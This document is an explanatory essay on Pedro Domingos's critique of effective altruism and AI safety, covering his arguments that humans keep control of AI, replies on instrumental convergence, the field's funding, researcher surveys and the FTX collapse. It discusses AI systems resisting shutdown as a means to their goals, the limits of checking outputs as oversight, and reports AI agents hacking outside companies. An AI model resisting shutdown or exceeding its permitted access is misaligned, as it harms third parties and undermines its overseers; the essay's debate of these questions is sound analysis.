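# Pedro Domingos's criticism of effective altruism and the AI safety movement

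## Domingos and his case against the AI safety movement

Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher and professor emeritus of computer science and engineering at the University of Washington, is one of the more combative critics of the idea that artificial intelligence threatens human survival. He criticizes both AI safety, meaning research and advocacy to prevent serious harm from AI, especially from very capable systems, and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and careers. Domingos regards AI safety as a movement rather than a science, and he sees effective altruism as the source of its ideology and funding.

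According to Domingos's own curriculum vitae, he studied electrical engineering at the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon before taking a doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, in 1997. His best-known technical work is on Markov logic networks, which combine logical rules with probability. A user writes down rules, say "friends of smokers smoke", and attaches a weight to each. The probability of a possible state of the world $x$ is then

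$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of rule $i$, $n_i(x)$ counts the cases in which the rule holds in $x$, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Breaking a rule makes a state less likely without ruling it out. Only as a weight goes to infinity does the rule become a hard constraint, an idea that turns up again in what Domingos says about controlling AI.

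Outside the field, Domingos is known for *The Master Algorithm* (2015), which sorts AI researchers into five "tribes" (those who work with symbolic logic, neural networks, evolution, Bayesian probability and analogy) and argues that human-level intelligence requires unifying their methods. His novel *2040: A Silicon Valley Satire* (2024) features an AI politician called PresiBot. In Brian Clegg's interview *Pedro Domingos* (2024), he said the tech world, "from the AI hype and fear" to its politics, was too ripe for satire to resist. The London Futurists Podcast episode *ChatGPT runs for president, with Pedro Domingos* describes him as a "trenchant critic" both of exaggerated claims for today's AI and of calls to constrain it.

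Domingos makes most of this criticism in posts on X, long podcast interviews and the novel, which makes it hard to hold him to a precise wording. Posts get repeated without their dates. The quotation site Quotewise credits him with the remark that AI doomers (a mostly hostile name for people who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe) become harder to believe as the public gets used to AI, but gives neither a date nor a source. Podcasts have dates, but people talk loosely on them, and transcription software introduces errors. In one listener's transcript, "utility function" appears as "to leave function". The novel is even harder to use as evidence of his views, because it is satire and a foolish character doesn't necessarily speak for the author. A segment of a 2024 interview on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast on AI research, is titled "Satire as a shield for criticism?" Domingos's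 views on controlling AI are on record in some detail, but his views on effective altruism are much more scattered, so any orderly statement of the latter is a reconstruction.

### Why effective altruists turned to AI

Effective altruism did not begin with AI. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) traces it to two small Oxford nonprofits: Giving What We Can, founded in 2009 to identify the most effective charities and get people to pledge part of their income to them, and 80,000 Hours, founded two years later to advise on careers. Both had to compare causes that have little in common, such as malaria and factory farming. Effective altruists do this by asking how large a problem is (its scale), how much progress extra effort would buy (its tractability) and how few resources already go to it (its neglectedness). 80,000 Hours writes the test as a product in which the middle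 terms cancel:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

The argument depends heavily on neglectedness. An extra million dollars adds 10% to a field that spends ten million a year, but only 0.01% to one that spends ten billion. If the two problems match in scale and tractability, the money does a thousand times as much good in the smaller field.

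AI scored well on this test, at least by the movement's own estimates. Few people worked on its long-run dangers in the 2010s, and the scale was extreme because some of those dangers were existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, raises the stakes further by counting everyone who might otherwise have lived. But the argument doesn't depend on longtermism, since a 1% chance of AI killing everyone now alive would mean about 80 million expected deaths. Tractability was always the weakest of the three criteria, because nobody had shown that early research would help.

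The movement also had internal doubters. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports that these arguments had redirected millions of dollars and many careers. Garfinkel, a researcher at the institute, supported expanding the field but wanted much better analysis of the arguments before he would urge people to leave other good work for it.

Everything in this reckoning hangs on the probability of disaster, and that is where Domingos parts company with it.

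### Why Domingos thinks humans keep control

Some of his confidence comes from a low opinion of current systems. Calum Chace, co-host of the London Futurists Podcast, wrote up an April 2023 conversation with him in *Pedro Domingos*. Asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human) might arrive, Domingos said "a hundred years – give or take an order of magnitude", which means anywhere from ten years to a thousand. He thought arrival within ten years was about as likely as being struck by lightning. He called GPT-4, then the leading language model, stupid, though it looked smart to people because it had read the whole web. He therefore saw smarter AI as the remedy for bad automated decisions about loans or prison terms. GPT-4 was a month old at the time, and models have improved so much since then that his premise that they are stupid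 is less convincing now. His argument about control is more durable, because he means it to apply to powerful AI too.

Domingos set out part of his case in Machine Learning Street Talk's *#96 Prof. PEDRO DOMINGOS* (2022), in a segment on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The discussion focused on utility functions, which assign each outcome a number that an agent tries to make as high as possible. The standard cautionary tale is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose utility function counts only paperclips, so it turns everything within reach, including people, into more of them.

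Domingos also criticised simple utility functions, citing the enormous amount of AI that companies use to maximise engagement, a function that leaves out too much. He gave three answers to the danger, according to a rough transcript from Machine Learning Street Talk. The first was that designers should keep enriching the function, with the AI's help, a job that never ends. He agreed with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, that AIs should spend half their time working out what the function is and the other half maximising it. The second was that designers should impose hard constraints, which he described as terms with infinite weight. The third, and his main reason for finding the paperclip story "silly", was that the paperclip factory would share the world with "a million other AIs", each with its own goal, so none could gather enough power to do such damage.

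Some of these answers are much stronger than others. In his answer about Russell, Domingos concedes more than he seems to notice. Russell wants machines to stay uncertain about human objectives because he thinks a machine certain of a fixed objective will pursue it even if people object. The people Domingos criticises would describe the alignment problem the same way.

Infinite weights are difficult to use in practice. If every available action carries some tiny chance of breaking the constraint, every action has an expected utility of minus infinity and the rule cannot rank them. The designer then has to decide how much risk to tolerate, so the constraint is no longer quite hard.

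The million rival AIs would help against a single runaway machine, but only if they really were rivals. Many copies of a few models, or systems that gain by cooperating, would check one another less. A balance of power among AIs protects humans only if some of the powerful ones side with humans.

In the London Futurists conversation, Domingos added the more general argument that humans will always control an AI's objective function because they write it. He said the AI may develop sub-objectives that nobody chose, but people can keep checking its outputs for violations, and "solving AI problems is exponentially hard, but checking the solutions is easy". For example, filling in a large Sudoku grid may take a vast search, while anyone can confirm that a finished grid obeys the rules. Chace reports Domingos's speculation that most people may one day work full time checking that AI systems stick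 to their objectives.

I think this is the best argument he has, and it does hold wherever a quick and reliable test exists.

Many outputs can't be checked quickly. It may take years to learn whether a lending policy or a piece of medical advice was sound. People also want assurance that a powerful system will never do certain things on any input, which is a different problem from checking a single output. One bad input proves that a logic circuit is faulty, but showing that no bad input exists is co-NP-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it intractable in general. Domingos could reply that nobody needs this universal guarantee if people check each output as it comes. That works as long as the harm is visible at the time and the system doesn't act until the check is finished.

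The premise that humans write the objective also needs qualifying. Engineers write a training objective, a score that training pushes upwards, but they do not write what the trained network will aim at in situations unlike its training. London Futurists Podcast's *Against pausing AI research, with Pedro Domingos* (2023) discussed this worry using an example from evolution on each side: humans bred wolves into dogs that pose no threat to them, yet humans themselves pursue goals contrary to their in-built genetic drives. The episode also covered the "King Midas problem", which control over the wording of a goal does not prevent, because the system does exactly what the author wrote and the author regrets it.

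### Leventov's reply

Roman Leventov, who writes on AI alignment, responded to the December 2022 interview by accusing both Domingos and the host, Tim Scarfe, of attacking a straw man. He said they had reduced alignment to utility maximisation, an idea that the community on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this thinking began, itself considered refuted. He also criticised how Domingos dealt with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation, because those means serve almost any goal. When Scarfe raised it, Domingos answered that paperclip maximisation was silly. Leventov argued that instrumental convergence does not require a utility maximiser and would emerge in any reasonable agent architecture, including the one proposed by Yann LeCun, himself a sceptic about AI risk.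 He also objected to Domingos's calling AIs mere tools, arguing that they are better understood as agents.

The charge that Domingos attacked a dated view is only partly right. The view came from the field itself. *AI Alignment*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's founding organisations, opens with agents and their utility functions and argues that coherent decisions imply such a function. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, still adjusts agents to maximise a sum of rewards. Leventov's evidence that the community had moved on was one popular post, which shows that opinion had changed more than that the view had been refuted.

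Leventov is right about instrumental convergence, which is the point that matters. The claim is that a capable planner with almost any long-range goal has reason to avoid being switched off, and calling the paperclip story unrealistic rebuts only an illustration of it. Leventov overreaches when he says "any reasonable" architecture would behave this way, since he offers no proof, and he doesn't answer Domingos's argument about a million rival AIs. He also grants that Domingos's recipe of half learning the goal and half pursuing it is right at a crude level. His reply therefore shows a gap in Domingos's case but doesn't show that the danger is real.

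The debate has also turned to a question that neither of them covered. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Joe Carlsmith*, the host suggested to Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, that GPT-4 understands human values and does not look like a paperclip maximiser. This is a better argument for Domingos's position than the one he made. The usual answer is that a system may understand and describe human values well but still not act on them.

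### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Domingos tweeted that it was "an April Fools' joke that came out a few days early".

According to Chace, Domingos thought the letter's alarm was out of all proportion to what AI could do, and he was shocked that real experts had signed it. He ridiculed its warnings that language models would flood the internet with misinformation or soon destroy all human jobs. (He later told Clegg that disinformation already floods social media and that AI-based filters keep it in check.) He found it laughable that experts and regulators could make AI safe beyond reasonable doubt in six months, when societies still have not agreed how to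 regulate the internet after half a century. He also argued that a pause would restrain the wrong people, because criminals and hostile governments would carry on. He compared stopping the better actors to forbidding improvements to police cars while criminals' cars got faster.

The objection about six months is hard to answer, and people far more worried than Domingos agree with part of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a complete halt, wanted an indefinite ban that would last until someone could assure safety. The police-car comparison is weaker because it assumes that the most advanced models mainly help the police, when criminals can rent or steal the same models.

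Domingos thought it worthwhile for some people, though not a majority, to study existential risk, but he doubted that the work would prove useful because AGI would probably look nothing like today's systems. The effective altruists' arithmetic does not obviously contradict this modest conclusion. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing eight billion people still comes to 80,000 expected deaths, which would justify some effort. How much effort depends on the other two terms.

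Not everyone who doubts AGI shares Domingos's politics. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a position paper from an organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, also criticises longtermism and effective altruism and argues that superintelligence gets outsized attention, but concludes that existing models already need urgent governance. By contrast, Domingos's August 2024 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk was titled *AI should NOT be regulated at all!*

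### From the risk to the movement

Domingos's case against the movement, put as plainly as possible, comes to three claims:

- Effective altruism supplies AI safety with its ideas and its money.
- Effective altruism's record discredits it as a guide to AI.
- AI safety organisations do advocacy and call it science.

The record in question consists mostly of two episodes. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, defrauded its clients, and OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Fortune (2023) found a link to effective altruism both at FTX and on OpenAI's board.

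Domingos's claims can be reconstructed as an argument that depends on his view of the risk. If AI poses no existential threat, and this is fairly clear to anyone who understands the technology, then it is odd that so many intelligent people, including some leading AI researchers, believe otherwise, and their belief needs an explanation other than the evidence. That explanation could be a movement with a moral theory that magnifies small probabilities and money to spend on people who take them seriously. But if the threat is real, effective altruists noticed a neglected danger early and paid for work on it, which is what they say they exist to do.

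The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true, so the claims about ideas and money cannot replace the argument about control. They can still matter to someone who cannot judge that argument and has to rely on how many experts are worried. If a hundred researchers reached the same conclusion separately, their agreement is strong evidence. It is much weaker evidence, perhaps little stronger than the books alone, if they learned the conclusion from the same few books and are paid by the same few donors. At most, then, the claim about ideas and money helps Domingos by weakening the evidence from expert agreement, and how much it does so depends on how much of the concern about AI comes from effective altruism.

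## Whether AI safety's ideas and money come from effective altruism

Domingos does not always blame effective altruism for people's fear of AI. In *#149 Pedro Domingos* (2023), an interview on the Portuguese podcast 45 Graus, he put the chance of catastrophe at 0.001% and said the worry comes mainly from people who know nothing about AI. He made exceptions for Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leaders of neural network research, and thought it worth understanding why people like them had started to worry. Otherwise he blamed science fiction, a bad analogy between machines and people, and a fear instinct that evolved for dangers like lions in the bushes.

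Domingos has also talked about effective altruism. The chapter list on Metacast, a podcast directory, labels eleven minutes of his December 2022 interview "EA/consequentialism/Utility" (consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only by their results). The label suggests he discussed ethics more than donors, and no dated remark of his about who funds AI safety has turned up. Other critics have argued in much more detail that the field's money comes from effective altruism, so their version is the one worth testing. They mix up who first thought of the danger, who paid for work on it, and whether the field could manage today without effective altruists.

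### An older idea

People have worried about controlling intelligent machines for nearly as long as computers have existed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, a concern now called the alignment problem. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

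The Last Invention's podcast episode *The AI Doomers* (2025) traces today's AI safety movement to the Extropians, a circle of techno-optimists that formed in the 1980s. Eliezer Yudkowsky came out of that circle. In 2000 he co-founded the institute that became MIRI because he wanted superintelligence sooner, but within a few years he had decided that nobody knew how to control one. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had posted on the Extropians' mailing list, published a paper on existential risks in 2002 and the paperclip story in 2003. According to Rao's *EA Safety* (2026), the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, began with a blog in around 2006 or 2007. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and later one of the field's main donors, came under Yudkowsky's influence in 2009, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn*.

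Effective altruists chose their name only in 2011. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* recounts that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with two colleagues, launched the Centre for Effective Altruism the following February. By then AI safety already had its main arguments, MIRI and an important donor. The claim that effective altruism supplied the ideas is therefore historically wrong, since most of them came at least a decade earlier and Good's came nearly half a century earlier.

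Effective altruism did bring people into AI safety. Techdirt complains that people came to the movement to end global poverty and stayed for AI doom, and something like that did happen to some of them. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) follows a student named Mukobi, who cared about farm animals and found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. After he joined Stanford's effective altruism club, he came to want to bring alignment research to the university. He took the route that critics describe, though one student proves little about a whole field.

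Some critics avoid the problem of dates by criticizing a broader set of ideas than effective altruism. In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping philosophies that starts with transhumanism and ends with effective altruism and longtermism. *P(doom)* (Mathur 2026) describes these as a chronological sequence. Rao includes the rationalists in what he calls the "EA formation". If "effective altruism" means all of that, then Domingos's claim about ideas is close to true, since most of these people read one another and many were friends. But the claim is then about a social network, and it no longer follows that a fault in effective altruism's moral theory undermines the arguments about AI, including those of Good, who had never heard of effective altruism.

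### The grants

The claim is much more accurate about money than about ideas, although the first large sum came from outside effective altruism. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015; Fortune (2020) reported that Bostrom's views had influenced him. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added about $1.2 million. *Timeline of AI safety* dates a change in funding to 2017, when Tallinn paid for a new grants programme, effective altruists opened a fund for long-term causes and Open Philanthropy made several grants.

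Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives estimated totals for the two biggest sources since then. The figures for the Future Fund come from the fund's own June 2022 update. Bankman-Fried financed the fund until FTX collapsed that November.

| Funder | All grants | AI safety grants | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since 2025) | over $4 billion | $336 million | since 2014 |
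| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mainly Tallinn) | $141 million | 86% of the 2025 round | since 2019 |
| Future Fund | $132 million in 262 grants | about $32 million | February to June 2022 |

According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy provides about 60% of the field's external funding, and Tallinn ranks second, with more than $150 million over his lifetime. In 2024 Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* page, while Tallinn gave $51 million, most of it for AI safety. The field relies on so few funders that many independent groups would close if Moskovitz and Tallinn both lost interest.

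AI safety depends on effective altruism more than effective altruism depends on AI safety, which has received only about a twelfth of Open Philanthropy's money. Tallinn may not be an effective altruist. In *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, Kahn (2022) listed him, with Musk and Sam Altman, among investors who share many of effective altruism's beliefs about AI but don't necessarily belong to the movement.

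The Future Fund's pledges mattered more than its payments. Kahn reported that it had pledged $160 million to various causes by November 2022 and had talked of giving up to $1 billion a year. Its advisers then resigned, saying they expected it to default on most of its current grants, so adding up pledges will overstate how much money reached researchers.

Counting only external grants also leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety. Britain's government announced £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became its AI Safety Institute, more than a third of what Open Philanthropy has given the field since 2014. Companies pay their own safety staff but publish no comparable accounts. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligence, and broke up the team responsible within a year. Nobody therefore knows what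 share of all safety work effective altruists pay for, but it must be well below their share of the grants.

Effective altruists' money has also gone into building AI. Bankman-Fried led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. About $500 million of that came from his businesses, roughly fifteen times what the Future Fund had granted for AI safety by June 2022.

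### Weiss-Blatt's map and Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, has spent years mapping the hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and concludes that the "inflated ecosystem" is a top-down movement with no grassroots.

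In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reports his argument and her estimate that the donors had spent more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agree.

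The billion-dollar total is plausible, but it depends heavily on one windfall and is a poor measure of effective altruists' steady influence. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, Tallinn's lifetime giving and the Future Fund's $32 million come to a little over $500 million. Much of the rest is probably Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute, a joke cryptocurrency worth some $665 million on paper.

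A map of this kind also can't show which way the influence ran. Funders look for people who already agree with them, so one would expect groups to share a donor and a vocabulary whether the money created their worry or they already had it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups were "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. He also said that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about.

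Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. In the same polling, which Stanford's AI Index reported, the figure was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. American philanthropy is unlikely to explain the low Dutch figure.

### The attacks of 2026

In September 2026 the argument moved from Sacks's posts to official accounts. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". According to Mathur, an account linked to the department also posted a picture of Trump captioned "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just warned loudly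 and publicly about AI, and Trump had rejected an international slowdown.

That month a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela, among the people who built the network. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy.

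The memo is right that AI safety has ties to effective altruism. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, found that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei has said "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother also denies being a member. Those denials don't contradict the hiring history, since a company can recruit from a movement and its leaders can later find the label embarrassing. But calling Amodei a founder of effective altruism goes too far, since the founders were Ord and MacAskill.

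The campaign seems to have failed as propaganda. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and notes that anti-AI feeling appeared to have grown since the attacks began. The poll weakens Adelstein's point that ordinary people worry about other things. Sacks could attribute the concern to the donors' message finally reaching the public, but Curi and Caputo mention a simpler cause, a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies.

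Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 may change the funding more than any of this. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and slipped towards $1 trillion within days. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* expects the new AI fortunes to flow through a few organisations close to effective altruism, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Moskovitz and Tuna had already moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, and Tallinn led the company's first big investment round. If one per cent of a trillion dollars went to AI safety, that would be about thirty times everything Open Philanthropy has given the field. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, considers the prospect of billions more for the movement dangerous in itself.

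Money like that would make safety work depend on an AI company's share price. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes the opposite complaint to Sacks's, arguing that the movement has grown too close to the companies, and too open to handing the future to AI, to lead any effort against them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and is one of the field's best-known organisers, also criticises the ideology that supposedly runs the field. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians (people who want the greatest total happiness, whoever has it) at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs.

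Sacks and Williams could each be partly right. A donor who owns Anthropic shares has some reason to welcome rules that burden its rivals and a strong reason to dislike a ban that would stop everyone. These incentives would favour talking about danger over acting to halt it. Neither critic's argument settles whether donors have behaved this way.

### What AI researchers believe

If effective altruist grants were the main cause of alarm about AI, that alarm should be rare among AI researchers who never received one. Domingos thinks it is. He said on 45 Graus that 99% of people in AI do daily work far removed from these worries, and for good reason. But their daily work doesn't show whether they share the worries, since someone who works on image recognition can still think superintelligence might be dangerous.

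Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a forecasting group, and her colleagues put the question to researchers directly in October 2023. They wrote to people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and offered payment for answering, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues report that:

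- the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, depending on the wording;
- between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, again depending on the wording;
- 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones.

A median of 5% is five thousand times Domingos's figure. Most of these researchers were also optimists on balance, so "doomer" is a poor description of them.

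The survey has weaknesses. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, although the team tried to limit what the invitation revealed about the questions. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but they did not give the same chance to machines being able to fully automate every occupation until 2116, even though the two outcomes are nearly the same. People who answer like that do not have a stable estimate of the probability of extinction. Skill at building AI also doesn't prove skill at forecasting. Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts, so a determined critic could add the survey to Weiss-Blatt's map.

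Still, it is hard to conclude from these numbers that concern about AI risk is a fringe belief sustained by a few donors. A low response rate might inflate the share of worried researchers, but even if every non-respondent dismissed the danger, several hundred published AI researchers gave it at least a 5% chance.

### When the source of a belief matters

Adelstein told Roytburg that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against" a serious risk. A little probability theory shows how far the point goes. Let $D$ be the claim that advanced AI is seriously dangerous and $A$ the event that a researcher announces it is. Then

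$$\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(\text{not }D\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(A\mid \text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}$$

Suppose a researcher with nothing at stake would announce a danger 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The announcement then multiplies the odds of danger by nine. For a researcher whose salary depends on finding danger, those figures might be 95% and 80%, so the announcement multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Biased funding can therefore make testimony nearly worthless, but the testimony is evidence of safety only if the researcher is more likely to announce a danger when it isn't real than when it is.

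How much to discount a claim because of who funded it also depends on the kind of claim. The funder doesn't matter for a mathematical proof, or for an experiment that a hostile laboratory can repeat. But an estimate of the chance of extinction is a judgement that outsiders cannot check, so the funder's interest matters a good deal. The donors' interest here is mostly in having been right, which is still a motive, though a weaker one than a tobacco company's.

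Some effective altruist funders invited challenges to their views on AI risk. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of that risk in either direction. The fund collapsed before it could judge the entries, and Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest the next year. A funder that only wanted reassurance would not have asked for objections, though Open Philanthropy's own people judged its contest.

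A rough test for an individual researcher is whether the worry or the money came first. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI, after a long and well-paid career in which effective altruists played no part. Bengio began speaking publicly about those dangers that same spring, before his nonprofit, LawZero, took money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

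## What the FTX collapse and OpenAI's board crisis show

People who cannot check an estimate of extinction risk themselves have good reason to ask how sound the forecasters' judgment has been on other matters. Critics of effective altruism usually point to FTX and OpenAI. Domingos's objection to the movement's ethics does not depend on either case, but it fits what went wrong at FTX rather well.

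### Domingos on utility

Machine Learning Street Talk released its long interview with Domingos on 30 December 2022, seven weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. No dated remark by him about FTX's collapse or OpenAI's board has been found, and the objection below is reconstructed from his remarks about utility in that interview.

In the rough transcript from Machine Learning Street Talk, Domingos calls utilities "emergent", products of the same natural processes as everything else, including the people who try to influence them. Leventov reports that Domingos sees the world as "a system of interlocked (and sometimes conflicting) utility functions". In such a world, nobody can consult a master function. An effective altruist who spends a career increasing one quantity, such as total happiness, makes the same mistake Domingos finds in companies whose AI maximises engagement. The omissions from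 such a narrow function do more harm the harder anyone tries to maximise it.

Domingos may agree with the movement on one point despite his criticism. Leventov credits him with the view that people's inherited intuitions no longer fit the world they have built, and gives the discount rate for the future as an example. Someone who discounts at a yearly rate $r$ multiplies a benefit $t$ years away by $1/(1+r)^t$. At 3%, one life today counts as much as about 2.6 million lives five centuries from now. Longtermists reject this discounting and count the lives equally. If Domingos meant that evolution left people too impatient, which is the natural reading, he shares the longtermists' premise that people give the future too little weight.

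Effective altruists can also answer that a donor who chooses between malaria nets and cancer research is comparing lives and suffering, even if nobody writes the comparison down. Many of them divide their confidence among several moral theories, which is close to Domingos's advice to keep working out what the function is. His objection is strongest against someone who is sure of one simple function and acts on it without limit.

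### The 51% bet

Sam Bankman-Fried at least talked like that person. As a student at MIT he met MacAskill, who suggested "earning to give", or taking a lucrative job to donate the income. Levine (2026), in *Matt Levine’s Money Stuff*, remembers FTX as a hugely profitable business that inexperienced young people ran sloppily from luxury apartments in the Bahamas, and whose founder openly wanted a fortune to give away. Beaty and Gamboa (2022), in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*, cite an estimate that his fortune was $24 billion earlier that year.

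FTX had been secretly passing its customers' deposits to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen had put a thought experiment to him. A game has a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world, by adding a second Earth, and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would play, with some caveats about whether the second Earth really added value, and he didn't back away when Cowen asked about playing again and again. If the world is worth $V$ at the start, then after $n$ rounds

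$$P(\text{anything survives}) = 0.51^n, \qquad E[\text{value}] = (0.51\times 2)^n\,V = 1.02^n\,V$$

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2V | 1.02V |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024V | 1.22V |
| 100 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ V | 7.2V |

Playing one more round always has the higher expected value, so a player who maximises expected value never stops and loses everything with probability one. This makes the plan the worst one available, even though each step looks like an improvement.

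To accept the bet, a consequentialist, who judges acts purely by their results, must also assume that a second Earth is worth exactly as much as the first and that only the average outcome counts. They can reject either assumption and refuse to play. The philosopher Lara Buchak, for instance, lets a cautious agent give less than full weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case. If the agent squares that chance, the gamble is worth 0.51² × 2, or about 0.52 of the world as it stands, and the agent declines at once.

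Still, effective altruists tend to make both assumptions in their everyday calculations. They argue for working on AI by multiplying a small chance of extinction by the number of people alive. Bankman-Fried performed the same operation, but more consistently, and he was willing to state it on a podcast.

### From the bet to the fraud

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, gave the best evidence that Bankman-Fried meant what he said about ethics. She testified at his trial that he rejected rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" and that the only rule he recognised was to maximise utility. She also said he would accept a coin flip that could destroy the world if winning made the world more than twice as good. Fortune instead called the high-minded talk "flimflam to justify robbing people". Bankman-Fried himself told a Vox reporter days after the bankruptcy that much of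 his talk about ethics had been a front.

The critics don't have to choose between these accounts. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder in Beaty and Gamboa's headline and the movement's largest donor, thought effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient rationalisation for it, and that either would be bad.

Other leaders distanced the movement from the alleged fraud more firmly. MacAskill, until then an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, wrote that if there had been fraud, those involved had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". This is a fair account of what the movement teaches. It never advised donors or job-seekers to commit fraud, and MacAskill had warned in print against doing harm for the greater good. A consequentialist can add that the fraud failed even as a way of doing good, since it ruined customers,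 destroyed the fund and disgraced the cause.

That last defence is weaker than it looks, because it relies on the person with access to the money to judge correctly the chance of getting caught. People tend to underestimate that chance when they want to do something. A flat rule against stealing protects customers even when the owner is overconfident.

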